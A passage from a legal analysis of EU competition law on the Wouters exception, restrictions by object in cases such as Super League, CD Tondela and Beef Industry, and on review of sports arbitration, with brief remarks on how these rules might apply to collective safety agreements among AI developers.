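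The Court has since repeated the limit in almost the same words, in paragraph 92 of *CD Tondela* on 30 April 2026 and paragraph 37 of *ROGON* on 9 July 2026. Paragraph 61 of *ROGON* nevertheless seems to revive the older case law. The German federal court had asked whether the exception can cover a federation's rules that also affect outsiders, in that case players' agents. The Court answered that it can, and added there that it had "already accepted" that the exception may apply to a professional organisation's rules on minimum fees, although clients are outsiders too. It cited *Consiglio Nazionale dei Geologi* and paragraphs 53 to 55 of *CHEZ Elektro*.

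Read alone, this is hard to reconcile with *Em akaunt BG*, which the Court did not mention in *ROGON*. If minimum fees set by a profession are a restriction by object, the exception cannot apply to them, so they cannot serve as an example of its use. Paragraph 53 of *CHEZ Elektro* is also the passage that the Court had explained away in January 2024.

The two judgments can be reconciled, though awkwardly. The Court cited the fee cases "by analogy", for the narrow point that a rule's effects on third parties do not by themselves rule out the exception. It also made the example subject to the exception's conditions, and in *ROGON* it counted the absence of an anticompetitive object among them (paragraphs 37 and 49). Some fee rules might meet that condition. The geologists' code, for instance, set a vague criterion for fees rather than a tariff, so a court might find that it restricted competition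 only by effect. This reading of the case is possible, but the Court has not adopted it.

A professional body would therefore be unwise to treat paragraph 61 as permission to fix minimum fees. In the next paragraph, the Court called it "essential" to ensure that rules of this kind do not have the object of restricting competition, and it included that condition in its formal answer to the German court (paragraph 64). Paragraph 61 is an illustration in the reasoning, so it cannot override that condition. It does show that the Court has not disowned the older judgments, even though it no longer follows everything it wrote in them.

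### A narrowing or a clarification?

The Wolters Kluwer commentary and Weatherill argue that the Court narrowed the exception in December 2023 and should have admitted it. They can point to the wording of *CHEZ Elektro* and to the Court's willingness in *API* to consider whether road safety justified a price floor. Practice before 2023 also supports them, because none of the Commission, the General Court and Rantos treated the limit as "necessarily apparent" from a 2008 judgment. The Commission kept the exception open in its 2017 skating decision, the General Court considered object and exception together, and Rantos thought an express classification unnecessary.

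Weatherill complains more about candour than about the result for football. In a blog post on the three judgments, Weatherill (2024) argued that UEFA may defend the European model of sport but not its own monopoly over competitions that respect that model.

The best case for treating the ruling as a clarification starts from *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008) rather than *MOTOE*. Irish beef processors had agreed to pay some of their number to leave an industry with too much capacity. The Court held that such an agreement could have an anticompetitive object even if it also pursued legitimate aims, and that those aims could count only under what is now Article 101(3). It cited this judgment in paragraph 187 of *Super League*. The reference to "consequential effects" in *Wouters* also supports this reading. The Court did not have to overturn the result of any earlier case, because the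 exception had never been used to save a restriction that the Court had classified as by object.

The outcome for the skating union shows the continuity most clearly. In *On Thin Ice*, Vedder (2024) concludes that the ISU judgment largely confirms the Commission's assessment. This is right about the classification of the rules as a restriction by object, but the Commission had not treated that classification as ruling out the exception.

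The argument that the 2023 judgments narrowed the exception is stronger. *Beef Industry* concerned an industry's economic difficulties and did not discuss the Wouters exception. Years later, in *API* and *CHEZ Elektro*, the Court still applied the exception's conditions to fixed prices without first asking whether they were a restriction by object. The 2023 rule fits the results of the earlier cases but not the Court's reasoning in them. The disagreement is now about history, since the Court has repeated the limit often enough to settle the law.

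Whether the Court should have excluded restrictions by object from the exception remains open to debate. The Wolters Kluwer commentary calls the exclusion "a wholly unnecessary move" and would have treated an apparent anticompetitive object as one factor in the proportionality test. It warns that classification is uncertain, which may push parties towards Article 101(3) in any event, and asks whether the exception has become practically obsolete. The Brussels ruling on home-grown players shows that it has not, but the warning about uncertainty is sound. Advocate General Rantos and the Court examined the same football rules against the same precedents and disagreed. Rantos found no clear restriction by object and would have let FIFA and UEFA rely on the exception, while the Court found one and held that they could not.

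## How the Court decides whether a rule restricts competition by object

Since December 2023, a body has been able to plead a public-interest objective under the Wouters exception only if its rule does not restrict competition by object. Weatherill argued in *Changing the law without admitting it* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2024) that the definition of a restriction by object is therefore vital to how far private bodies can justify the way they regulate a market.

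A commentator on the blog EU Law Analysis worried that the Court would define restrictions by object too broadly, so that sports bodies could no longer explain the purpose of their rules. In 2026, after *CD Tondela*, a judgment on a pact between Portuguese football clubs, critics raised the opposite objection, that the Court was again considering an agreement's purpose when deciding whether it restricts competition by object.

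### Content, context and objective aims

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the test in paragraphs 161 to 168 of *Super League*. To decide whether an agreement is harmful enough by its nature to belong in the category, a court looks at three things:

1. The content of the agreement. The court asks whether its terms link it to a form of coordination that is harmful by nature, especially one that can create conditions of competition unlike the normal ones on that market. This explanation comes from paragraph 44 of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026).
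2. Its economic and legal context. This includes the nature of the products or services, and how the market is structured and really works (*Super League*, paragraph 166).
3. Its objective aims, meaning what the agreement seeks to achieve as far as competition is concerned. Good intentions are not decisive (paragraph 167).

The court must then give precise reasons why the conduct is harmful enough (paragraph 168).

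Suspicious terms are not enough on their own to establish a restriction by object (*CD Tondela*, paragraph 56), because the context can change the result in either direction. On this point the Court relied on *Banco BPN*, its 2024 judgment on Portuguese banks that had exchanged information. Some conduct has an anticompetitive object only under certain market conditions. Other conduct looks harmful, but particular circumstances can show that it is not harmful enough to count as a restriction by object (*CD Tondela*, paragraph 49). The law firm Clifford Chance concludes in *When Is a No-Poach Agreement a ‘By-Object’ Restriction?* (2026) that context can displace a first impression as well as confirm it.

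A court that examines context does not have to examine effects, whether actual or potential, negative or positive (*Super League*, paragraph 166). In practice, the two are hard to separate. *Tondela* (2026), a post on the barristers' blog Competition Bulletin, points out that the Court had used the same description of context in *Allianz Hungária*, a judgment that many lawyers criticised for blurring the distinction between object and effect. It adds that a court that has studied a market in depth has already done much of the work needed for an effects analysis. The two analyses still differ, because a court examining context does not have to compare the market with and without the agreement.

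### Core cartels and other conduct

The Court divides restrictions by object into two groups. The core group consists of classic cartels over prices, capacity or customers, which tend to raise prices or reduce supply (*Super League*, paragraph 163). The other, looser group includes agreements that shut competitors out of a market and certain decisions by associations of undertakings, which may have an anticompetitive object "without necessarily being equally harmful to competition" (paragraph 164). In *CD Tondela* the Court added that conduct in this group must have a "manifest anticompetitive rationale", a phrase it took from Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou (paragraph 41).

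Both groups can concern what businesses buy as well as what they sell. Rivals can restrict competition by object if they jointly fix the prices they pay for supplies, divide suppliers among themselves, or agree to limit competition for highly skilled workers (paragraph 42).

The grouping affects how much context a court has to study. For a core cartel, it can consider only what is strictly necessary to establish the restriction. For other conduct, it must look more deeply and, where necessary, take account of the regulatory and institutional framework (paragraphs 46 to 48). For instance, an authority need not study the building-stone trade at length before condemning two quarry owners who divide their customers between them. If a professional body limits how its members may advertise, the authority would have to consider how that profession works and who supervises it.

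Giorgio Monti, professor of competition law at Tilburg University, sees no benefit in the division. In *The Tondela Judgment*, on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, he notes that the Court seems unsure where the border lies. In paragraph 41 it places agreements that exclude competitors in the less harmful group, but in paragraph 47 it lists the exclusion of potential competitors among the most harmful cartels. Monti would prefer a sliding scale, with courts needing more evidence about context when it is less clear that the conduct does harm. *Tondela Ruling* (2026), on the Spanish law blog Derecho Mercantil España, asks more bluntly whether authorities are now supposed to rank all anticompetitive behaviour, and where Article 101(1) contains such a ranking.

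Monti's scale describes the Court's practice better than the two groups do. In paragraph 49 the Court requires authorities to check the context in both groups, so even an agreement that looks like a core cartel can turn out not to be one. But an authority that can show price fixing still has a much easier task than one that challenges an unfamiliar kind of rule.

### A plan to rescue the Irish beef industry

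The main precedent on good intentions is the European Court of Justice's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008). Irish slaughterhouses had about 32% more capacity than they needed even at peak times. In 1998 a study for the Irish Government and the industry recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, with those who stayed compensating those who left. A ministerial task force came to similar conclusions a year later.

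In 2002 the ten principal processors, with about 93% of the market, formed a company to carry out the plan. They wanted to remove about a quarter of the industry's capacity, equivalent to 420,000 cattle a year. A processor that left would close its plant or sell it only to buyers outside the island of Ireland, although the remaining processors could take equipment as back-up or for spare parts. The departing processor would also keep its land out of beef processing for five years and not compete for two years. The remaining processors would pay for the plan through a levy of €2 per animal up to their usual volume and €11 per animal above that.

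The Irish competition authority challenged the plan in the High Court, which dismissed its application. On appeal, the Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the plan restricted competition by object. The processors argued that they wanted to make the industry more competitive. They said total output would not fall because the remaining plants could meet all demand. Up to 90% of that demand came from abroad, and on the Irish market four large retailers had enough buying power to hold prices down.

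The Court of Justice found a restriction by object. The plan was meant to change the structure of the market by encouraging competitors to leave (paragraph 31). Without it, the processors could have improved their profits only by competing harder or by merging (paragraph 35). The contracts contained further restrictions. The €11 levy discouraged the remaining firms from growing beyond their usual volume, and the limits on selling plants kept newcomers out, because building a plant costs much more than taking one over (paragraphs 37 and 38). The restrictions were due to expire, but this made no difference because a time limit could matter at most under the exemption (paragraph 39).

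The Court held in paragraph 21 that even if the processors had acted only to remedy a crisis in their sector, that motive was irrelevant to the prohibition and could count only towards an exemption. A study for the Government and a ministerial task force had recommended the plan, but this did not help the processors, and the Court mentioned it only in its account of the background.

The processors never obtained an exemption either. They withdrew their claim in 2011, before the High Court had ruled, and agreed to pay a substantial part of the Irish authority's costs, according to the authority's own account (CCPC, *Agreements to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited*). The European Commission (2008) welcomed the Court of Justice's judgment as confirmation that competitors commit a hardcore restriction when they agree to limit capacity or production. The judgment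 is therefore an obvious precedent for agreements between AI developers to pause their work.

### Limits on recruitment in *Royal Antwerp*

The beef processors wanted to reduce the number of competitors. Other rules, such as football's home-grown quotas, leave all the competitors in place but limit one of the ways they compete. Clubs remain free to set their own ticket prices and wages, but they have less choice of players.

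In *Royal Antwerp*, the Court of Justice left the Brussels court to decide whether the quotas restricted competition for talented players by object or by effect. According to Weatherill's post on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, the Court was more cautious in paragraphs 108 to 111 of that judgment than in *Super League*.

Recruitment is a central parameter of competition in football because a team's results depend on its players, but not every limit on recruitment restricts competition by object. In *Diarra*, the Court found that FIFA's transfer rules did. In October 2026 the Brussels court found that the home-grown quotas did not. Both sets of rules limited recruitment, so the difference must lie in how severely they limited it and in how football works. A quota reserves some places on a list for players with a certain training, whereas FIFA's rules could deter every other club from hiring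 a particular player at all.

A commentator on EU Law Analysis saw the 2023 *Royal Antwerp* judgment as a sign that sport's special features might not even enter the legal analysis. The Brussels ruling also eases that concern, because the judges considered those features at length and upheld the quotas.

### The clubs' promise in *CD Tondela*

*CD Tondela* is the Court's fullest treatment of the object test since 2023. According to the law firm Ashurst's commentary *Moving the goalposts*, it was also the Court's first ruling on a standalone no-poach agreement, a promise between employers not to recruit one another's staff.

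The Portuguese league stopped play on 12 March 2020 because of Covid-19, with ten rounds of matches left in each of its two professional divisions. Nobody knew whether or when the season would resume. The league and the players' union began talks. On 7 April the league announced that the union had agreed to extend expiring contracts to the end of the delayed season, but the two sides had not agreed on pay cuts.

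On the same day, the presidents of the First Division clubs met by videoconference with the president of the league. They decided that no club would hire a player who unilaterally ended his contract by citing difficulties caused by the pandemic or exceptional decisions arising from it, such as the extension of the season. Second Division clubs joined them a day later. The league published both decisions as press releases.

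The Portuguese competition authority suspended the agreement for 90 days on 26 May, and the league and clubs accepted the suspension. The season ended in August. In April 2022 the authority decided that the agreement had restricted competition by object, and it fined the league and the clubs about €11.3 million in total, Ashurst reports. On appeal, the competition court in Santarém asked the Court of Justice whether the classification was right. The European Commission supported the authority, arguing that the agreement's object was anticompetitive whatever the economic context, and that the clubs had tried to use their market power over their employees in a crisis.

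The Court of Justice of the European Union began with the content of the agreement, on which it largely agreed with the authority. The clubs had given up their freedom to decide for themselves whether to recruit certain players, which was a "manifest restriction" of an essential parameter of competition (paragraph 53). Article 101(1) lists sharing "sources of supply" as an example of prohibited conduct, and the Court treated no-poach agreements as equivalent because they divide up a resource, the players (paragraph 54). They also weaken the workers' bargaining position and can indirectly hold down pay (paragraph 55).

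The context was more favourable to the clubs. Football clubs compete for ticket sales, sponsors and broadcasting income, but their success depends partly on playing each other. A league needs enough clubs and some equality of opportunity between them (paragraphs 59 to 61). Sporting associations may therefore seek some stability in squads during a season (paragraph 64). But the clubs had made a pact among themselves rather than adopting an association's rule, and the Court repeated from *Beef Industry* that each business must decide its own policy independently (paragraphs 70 and 71). The Portuguese court would have to check whether the league had endorsed the pact (paragraph 72).

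The agreement had two conflicting aims, to restrict competition for players and to keep squads together so that the remaining matches would be a fair contest (paragraph 86).

### Why the Court left the classification open

The Court of Justice left more to the national court in *CD Tondela* than it had in *Super League*. It left the Portuguese court alone to decide, "in a precise and reasoned manner", whether the agreement was harmful enough to be a restriction by object (paragraph 88). Monti reads this as a message to national courts to stop sending references when they only need to apply settled law.

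Commentators disagree about what result the Court expected. Ashurst believes the Court suggested that a restriction by object was unlikely to be found, because the unusual context and the aim of stable squads weighed against it. Clifford Chance warns against overstating the ruling and stresses that no-poach agreements will often be restrictions by object. The formal answer supports that warning, because the Court wrote that such an agreement "must be categorised" as a restriction by object unless an examination of its content, aims and context reveals specific reasons to the contrary (paragraph 89). A restriction by object is therefore the default finding, but in paragraphs 73 to 88 the Court also gave the Portuguese court most of the reasons it would need to depart from it.

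The Court said that a good aim may show that an agreement is not a restriction by object, not that it can save an agreement that is one. Some summaries of the judgment get this wrong. De Bandt's *CD Tondela (C-133/24)*, a law firm's note, describes it as allowing a restriction by object if the agreement also has a pro-competitive objective. Derecho Mercantil España describes it as a rule that cartels are prohibited unless they are benign. When an agreement is not a restriction by object, the authority can still try to prove that it has harmful effects. Monti thinks this would be difficult, especially after a court has found pro-competitive features in the agreement.

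The Court also did not expressly decide which group of restrictions a no-poach agreement belongs to. Clifford Chance puts the clubs' pact among the less obviously harmful conduct, because the Court examined its context in such detail. Competition Bulletin puts it with the cartels, because the Court called the restriction manifest. The long study of football's rules and institutions supports the first reading, while the comparison with sharing sources of supply supports the second. On either reading, the context could still prevent a finding that the agreement restricts competition by object.

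Monti also raises a difficulty about market power. Nearly all the clubs had joined the pact, so a footballer who walked out had few other places to work in Portugal. By contrast, if two of the hundreds of law firms in Brussels promised not to hire each other's secretaries, the secretaries could easily find work elsewhere. The Court gave no guidance on whether that promise would also be a restriction by object, and Monti fears that courts may infer that all no-hire promises are.

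### An emergency as context

In paragraph 74 the Court held that an event such as Covid-19 does not by itself justify an exception to the prohibition in Article 101(1). But in paragraph 76 it accepted that the pandemic could change the assessment of what the clubs had done, and it required the Portuguese court to take the circumstances into account.

Those circumstances were quite specific. The season was originally due to end on 30 June 2020, when many players' contracts also expired. If play resumed after that date, a rich club might have entered the last matches with players signed from a rival that could not afford to replace them (paragraphs 73 and 82). The pandemic was relevant because it disrupted the way clubs compete. A shortage of money alone would not have been enough.

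This also explains why a crisis could count in the football clubs' favour when it had not helped the beef processors. The processors faced overcapacity and low profits, which firms normally have to resolve by competing, and their plan would have spared them that competition. According to the Portuguese court, the clubs' pact preserved a form of competition that the pandemic would otherwise have distorted. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on accepting the court's account.

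There are reasons to doubt it. The clubs adopted the pact on the day the league announced that there was no deal on pay. A player who refused a pay cut and left could not join any other participating club, so the pact strengthened the clubs' position against him. The union had already accepted the extension of expiring contracts, which dealt with part of the threat to squads in a less restrictive way. The Court accepted that a league may forbid players to walk out during a season, except for valid reasons such as unpaid wages (paragraph 85), but the announced text of the pact contained no such exception. The Portuguese court could use these facts to find that the restriction on recruitment outweighed the aim of stable squads, though they do not settle the classification.

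Ashurst points to a related case, C-324/25, which a Lithuanian court referred in May 2025. It concerns basketball clubs that agreed not to pay players' salaries during the pandemic. That agreement concerns pay directly, whereas the Portuguese pact affected it only indirectly, so the clubs will find it harder to argue that the pandemic changed the nature of their agreement.

### Pro-competitive and neutral aims

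The Portuguese authority and the Commission objected that legitimate aims are not decisive in the object test, as the Court had said in *Super League*. The Court answered in paragraph 87 that an agreement that restricts competition in one respect and promotes it in another is "fundamentally different" from one whose parties restrict competition while pursuing a legitimate aim that is neutral for competition.

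Keeping squads stable counted as a pro-competitive aim because spectators pay to see which team is better, and a league's results are comparable only if the teams do not change substantially halfway through (paragraphs 84 and 85). By contrast, if clubs agreed to recruit fewer players in order to reduce air travel, their aim would be legitimate but would not promote competition between them, so it could not offset the restriction at this stage.

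Commentators differ slightly on how strict the distinction is. De Bandt takes it as firm, so neutral aims do not help a rule avoid being classed as a restriction by object. Competition Bulletin sees a hint that such aims are irrelevant, or at least less relevant. The firmer reading fits the rest of the judgment better, because the Court considers legitimate public-interest aims only under the Wouters exception.

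No court has applied the distinction to AI, but it would probably matter for a collective safety rule. Preventing accidents is a legitimate aim that is in itself neutral for competition. If the rule's content looked like a limit on output, the developers could not rely on its safety benefit to avoid classification as a restriction by object. They would have a stronger case if the rule also helped customers choose between rivals, for example by making safety test results comparable. A rule whose content and context are innocuous enough falls outside the object category even if its aim is only neutral, and the developers can then plead safety under the exception.

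### Does the public interest return through classification?

The main criticism of *CD Tondela* is that the Court ruled that the exception cannot apply to restrictions by object, but allowed similar arguments when deciding whether a rule is a restriction by object. Monti notes that paragraph 88 treats stable squads as a pro-competitive aim, which matters for classification, while paragraph 96 treats the regularity of sporting competitions, including a degree of squad stability, as an objective in the public interest, which matters for the exception. He sees no difference between the two, and asks what is left for Article 101(3) if both kinds of argument now belong under Article 101(1).

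He also notes that the Court did not explain what should happen if the clubs could have protected the season by milder means. The exception would then not apply, since the parties have to show that the restriction was necessary. It is uncertain whether the availability of milder means matters in the object test. The clubs could therefore benefit from their aim at the classification stage without first proving that they needed the pact to achieve it.

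Competition Bulletin replies that whatever the Portuguese court decides, it must base its decision on a "competition-based analysis" (paragraph 78), and that neutral aims do not carry the same weight. The court can take sporting considerations into account at this stage only if they bear on competition. Competition Bulletin adds that studying context more closely might lead courts to find more restrictions by object rather than fewer.

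The reply is correct about the Court's test, but it does not resolve Monti's difficulty. In football the same facts can support both arguments, and a capable lawyer will describe a public benefit as a benefit to competition wherever possible. The premise is also open to dispute. Monti notes that three clubs have won all but two Portuguese championships since 1936, which suggests the pact had little equality to preserve. Derecho Mercantil España denies that leagues need restrictions to keep their contests balanced, and argues that European leagues are more competitive without them.

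Still, the overlap is probably much smaller outside sport. A football club cannot sell a match without an opponent, so it has some basis for arguing that a restriction preserves competition. An AI company can sell its model even if its rivals go out of business, so it would need a different reason to claim that limiting competition benefits competition.

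## What the Court requires of bodies that control access to a market

The special features of football may still help the Portuguese clubs avoid a finding that their pact restricted competition by object, but they did not help FIFA and UEFA in *Super League*, because those bodies could decide without set criteria whether their own competitors entered the market. A body with the power to admit or exclude its competitors must meet a separate set of demands, the framework requirements.

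### A competitor that decides who may compete

A ferry company that also issued ferry permits would gain from every refusal, even if it acted honestly, and a rejected applicant could not tell whether the reason was safety or profit. In paragraph 133 of *Super League*, the Court of Justice of the European Union called this kind of dual role a conflict of interests. A business that decides, in law or in practice, who else may enter its market can shut competitors out or favour its own activity. Consumers then lose the products and new ideas that those competitors would have offered.

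Rules that give a body unlimited power over access to a market can breach competition law even if the body has never misused that power. In its appeal, the skating union objected that the case against it rested only on the possibility that it would use its rules to exclude competitors. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that a finding on that basis was consistent with its case law (*ISU*, paragraphs 143 and 144). The union also cited the betting ban in its Code of Ethics to justify its refusal to authorise an event in Dubai. The Court held that even a legitimate reason for that refusal would have been irrelevant, because the rules had an anticompetitive object however the union applied them (paragraph 156).

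### Greek motorcycle races and Portuguese accountants

In the main precedent, *MOTOE*, a Greek traffic law required anyone who wanted to hold a motorcycling event to get the consent of ELPA, the Automobile and Touring Club of Greece. ELPA also organised races and signed sponsorship, advertising and insurance contracts for them. MOTOE, a rival non-profit association, applied to hold races, but ELPA did not consent and the application failed. According to the case note *Case C-49/07, Motosykletistiki Omospondia Ellados NPID (MOTOE) v. Elliniko Dimosio*, the Greek court that referred the dispute observed that rejected applicants had no effective remedy.

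Advocate General Juliane Kokott accepted that ELPA could have objective reasons to refuse an event, such as safety or the need for uniform rules. But she thought the risk of abuse was particularly high, because ELPA had a conflict of interest and nothing restricted or controlled its decisions. The Court agreed in 2008. It added that ELPA's own events needed no consent, and that the Greek law could infringe the Treaty even if no abuse had occurred (*MOTOE*, paragraphs 49 to 52).

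In *MOTOE*, the Greek State committed the infringement because it had given ELPA its power. In paragraph 137 of *Super League*, the Court held that limits were "all the more necessary" for FIFA and UEFA because they had given themselves their power.

*OTOC* raised the same problem under Article 101. Portuguese law required the accountants' professional body, the OTOC, to set up compulsory training for its members. According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-1/12 Ordem dos Técnicos Oficiais de Contas* (2013), accountants had to earn an average of 35 training credits a year. Twelve had to come from short courses on new legislation and professional ethics that only the OTOC could teach. Other providers could compete to offer courses for the remaining credits, but they had to pay a fee and get the OTOC's approval for themselves and their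 courses.

The OTOC's own courses needed no approval. The conditions for other providers were vague, and the OTOC's decisions were not subject to any limits or review procedure. Providers also had to apply at least three months before a course began, so they could not quickly offer training on a current issue. The Portuguese competition authority fined the OTOC, and the Lisbon Court of Appeal referred the case to the Court of Justice.

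The Court ruled in 2013 that the training rules infringed Article 101 to the extent that they eliminated competition in a substantial part of the market and discriminated against other providers in the rest. It left the Lisbon court to verify whether they did, but observed that the restrictions seemed to go further than was needed to ensure the quality of accountants' work. Competition Bulletin (2013) treats the judgment as an application of *Wouters* in which the rules' objectives did not justify their effects.

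In 2023 the Court took from *MOTOE* the principle that a power over competitors needs limits, and from *OTOC* most of the detail about what those limits must be. But in *OTOC* it had treated the training rules as a restriction by effect. In paragraph 128 of *ISU* it went further and held that an unlimited power may restrict competition by object, again relying on consistency with Article 102. It gave a more convincing reason in paragraph 145, which is that a body with this power can decide how much competition it will face, and on what terms.

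### The framework requirements

The Court set out the requirements in paragraphs 135 to 138, 147, 148 and 151 of *Super League*, and in very similar terms in paragraphs 131 to 135 of *ISU*. In practice they demand the following:

1. The body must publish its criteria in an accessible form before it applies them. It cannot wait for an application and then decide what to ask for.
2. The criteria must be clear and precise enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. A requirement that events serve "the good of the sport" would probably fail, whereas a stated minimum of medical staff would be much easier to defend.
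3. The procedure must be transparent and non-discriminatory, and its time limits must not keep newcomers out. The OTOC's three-month rule shows how a deadline can do so.
4. The body may not ask more of outsiders than of itself. It also may not set identical conditions that outsiders cannot realistically meet because they lack its status or powers. For example, a federation might require every organiser to secure the support of 50 national associations. The condition would be the same for all, but those associations would be the federation's own members.
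5. Sanctions must follow criteria of their own and be proportionate in each case to the nature, duration and seriousness of the infringement. Under the skating union's rules, as Vedder explains, an athlete who competed in an unapproved event could lose the right to skate in the union's competitions for a set period or for life.
6. Effective review must be possible. This depends partly on the criteria, since a court cannot check a decision against a standard that does not exist.

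A long application form does not satisfy these requirements. Vedder reports that the skating union asked organisers for details such as their budget and television coverage, and for a declaration that they accepted its Code of Ethics. A newcomer thus had to show its budget to the body it hoped to compete with, but that body had published no standard for which answers would be good enough.

The requirements leave a body considerable freedom over the content of its criteria. A sports federation may insist on competitions based on merit and equal opportunity (*ISU*, paragraph 132) and may back its rules with penalties (*Super League*, paragraph 146). It may also remain both organiser and regulator, because the Court did not require FIFA and UEFA to hand approval decisions to someone independent. FIFA and UEFA can therefore still write the conditions their competitors must meet, and can draft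 them around their own way of organising football. The main safeguard against this is the ban on conditions that outsiders cannot realistically meet, but that ban is probably also the hardest requirement to apply, since the body will usually have a sporting reason for each condition.

### What follows if the framework is missing or present

Without the framework, the approval rule is an abuse under Article 102 (*Super League*, paragraph 147). Penalties that depend on the body's discretion are also an abuse, because nobody can verify whether they are justified in a particular case (paragraph 148). The Court also ruled out the defence of objective necessity for discretionary approval rules (paragraph 203).

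The rule is also a restriction by object under Article 101(1). The Court of Justice of the European Union reached this result in paragraphs 171 to 178 of *Super League* by examining the usual three elements: the rules' content, context and aims. The rules gave FIFA and UEFA power over new competitions and over the clubs and players that might take part. The context made an approval rule legitimate but could not justify the absence of criteria. The aims might include protecting the values of football, yet the rules allowed FIFA and UEFA to control access for every potential competitor. The penalties made entry even harder, since nobody can stage a football competition without clubs and players.

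The Wouters exception does not apply to restrictions by object, so the framework determines whether a body can use it. If a federation had no proper criteria when it refused a competition, no court will weigh its reason for refusing under the exception, however good that reason is.

Meeting the requirements removes this ground for finding a restriction by object, but the approval rule may still be unlawful. In paragraph 203 of *Super League* the Court wrote only that rules with a proper framework *could* be objectively justified, and in paragraph 131 of *ISU* it treated the criteria as relevant to restrictions by effect as well as by object. The published criteria might have an anticompetitive object, for instance if they reserved each region for one organiser. If they had no such object, a court would still have to examine the rule's effects. If those effects restricted competition appreciably,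 the body would have to show that its rule was necessary and proportionate under the exception.

*OTOC* shows why these later steps matter. Clear conditions, shorter deadlines and a right of appeal would have helped other training providers compete for 23 of the 35 credits. The other 12 would still have been reserved for the OTOC, because no approval procedure applied to them, and the OTOC would have needed to justify that reservation separately. Similarly, a federation could publish a precise rule that applies equally to everyone but is far stricter than its purpose requires.

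### Compulsory arbitration

The skating union had particular difficulty meeting the requirement of effective review, because its rules sent all disputes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, whose awards only the Swiss Federal Supreme Court could review. According to the Commission, Swiss case law did not allow that court to review the awards under EU competition law (*ISU*, paragraph 184). As a Swiss court, it also could not refer questions to the Court of Justice.

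The Commission objected that the arbitration rules gave the union a kind of immunity from EU competition law when it used its unlimited powers, though it did not regard the rules as an infringement in themselves. The General Court disagreed with the objection. It thought sport had a legitimate interest in a single specialised tribunal that could settle international disputes quickly and uniformly, and it noted that skaters and organisers could still sue for damages or complain to a competition authority.

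The Court of Justice of the European Union restored the Commission's finding. It accepted that parties may agree to arbitration and that courts may limit their review of awards. But Articles 101 and 102 belong to EU public policy, the fundamental rules that parties cannot contract out of, so the review must cover them. This is particularly important when one side has in practice imposed arbitration on the other (paragraph 193). The reviewing court must also be able to refer questions to the Court of Justice (paragraph 198).

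The Court found the alternatives that the General Court had relied on inadequate. Damages awarded some years later cannot replace a court's power to end an unlawful ban, because a skater's career is short (paragraph 201). A complaint to the Commission gives no right to a final decision on whether there was an infringement (paragraph 203).

The ruling concerned only disputes about sport as an economic activity within the EU, and it did not prevent the Court of Arbitration for Sport from hearing them first (paragraphs 190 and 191). The skaters had also questioned the arbitration court's independence, but the Court of Justice refused to consider that argument because nobody had raised it before the General Court (paragraphs 181 and 182). Duval, a researcher at the Asser Institute, nevertheless considers the ruling one of the least visible but potentially most consequential findings of the three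 judgments.

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *CJEU's Decision in International Skating Union v European Commission* (2024) argued that the arbitration rules were objectionable only as an accessory to the unlawful eligibility rules, so the union could repair the eligibility rules without changing the arbitration clause. The post conceded that this is hard to reconcile with paragraph 229 of the judgment, where the Court approved the Commission's corrective measures on arbitration. Paragraphs 134 and 197 are a greater obstacle because they make effective review one of the conditions for lawful approval rules. The union therefore could not fully repair its rules while no reviewing court could apply EU competition law.

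### *Seraing* and the role of national courts

*ISU* left it unclear whether sports bodies would have to move their arbitration into the EU. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) answered this on 1 August 2025 in *Royal Football Club Seraing*. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-600/23* (2025), recounts the facts. In 2015 a Belgian club had transferred part of the economic rights in some of its players to a Maltese company, Doyen Sports, in return for finance. FIFA, which prohibited such deals, fined the club and barred it from registering new players for several periods. The Court of Arbitration for Sport and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the penalties.

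The club then argued in Belgium that FIFA's rules breached EU law. Two Belgian courts held that the arbitration award had settled the matter. The Court of Justice held that national law may not treat an award as final in this way unless a court that can refer questions to the Court of Justice has first reviewed it against EU public policy. The same review is required before someone who was not a party to the arbitration can rely on the award as evidence against the club (paragraphs 109 to 115).

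The judgment allows sports bodies to keep arbitration in Switzerland. The Court accepted that compulsory arbitration can serve a legitimate purpose, such as uniform treatment of disputes (paragraph 94). A direct appeal to a court in the EU is not required, as long as any national court that has to consider the award, for example in a claim for compensation, can review it indirectly (paragraphs 99 and 100).

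In that review, the national court may accept the arbitrators' findings of fact, but it must be able to check how they interpreted EU law, what consequences they drew and how they classified the facts (paragraph 101). It must also be able to order an end to any infringement of the competition rules and award damages for it (paragraph 104). While the case is pending, it must be able to grant temporary relief and must set aside any national law or association rule that forbids such relief (paragraphs 105 to 107). FIFA's statutes had largely prohibited applications to ordinary courts for temporary relief (paragraph 97).

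Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* criticises the judgment for inviting courts to interfere outside the usual proceedings to annul or enforce an award, and warns that this could disrupt the whole system of review. The concern is reasonable for ordinary commercial arbitration, where the winner often needs a court's help to collect. It is less persuasive for sport, where a federation can enforce a ban itself by excluding the athlete from its events, as the skaters pointed out in *ISU* (paragraph 163). If courts could examine awards only when someone asked for enforcement, many bans would never come before them.

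*Seraing* concerned a club that had broken a rule on financing, not competitors' access to a market, and the dispute before the Belgian court depended on the EU's free movement rules (paragraph 89). But the Court confirmed that Articles 101 and 102 are also part of EU public policy (paragraph 88). A body that imposes arbitration on the people it regulates should therefore expect national courts to examine the resulting awards under competition law, even if it does not decide who may enter a market.

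### Bodies without dominance or a business of their own

FIFA, UEFA and the skating union all controlled their sports and sold their own competitions. Other private regulators, including an approval body set up by AI developers, may do neither. The 2023 judgments give only partial guidance on whether such bodies must meet the framework requirements.

Article 101, unlike Article 102, does not require dominance. In paragraph 126 of *ISU*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a power to control competitors' access to a market must be subject to restrictions, obligations and review, whatever its source. The Court mentioned powers granted by a State, powers that a dominant undertaking has acquired through its own conduct, and powers created by a decision of an association of undertakings, and it did not mention dominance for associations.

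The Court was concerned with bodies that can "authorise or prevent" a competitor's entry (paragraph 131), so not every association with a quality label must meet the requirements. A furniture trade association has no such power if makers can sell perfectly well without its label, but it may have that power if shops refuse to stock unlabelled furniture. FIFA and UEFA had no legal monopoly either, and in theory anyone could have started a competition outside their system. The Court disregarded this because no such competition would have been viable in practice (*Super League*, paragraph 149).

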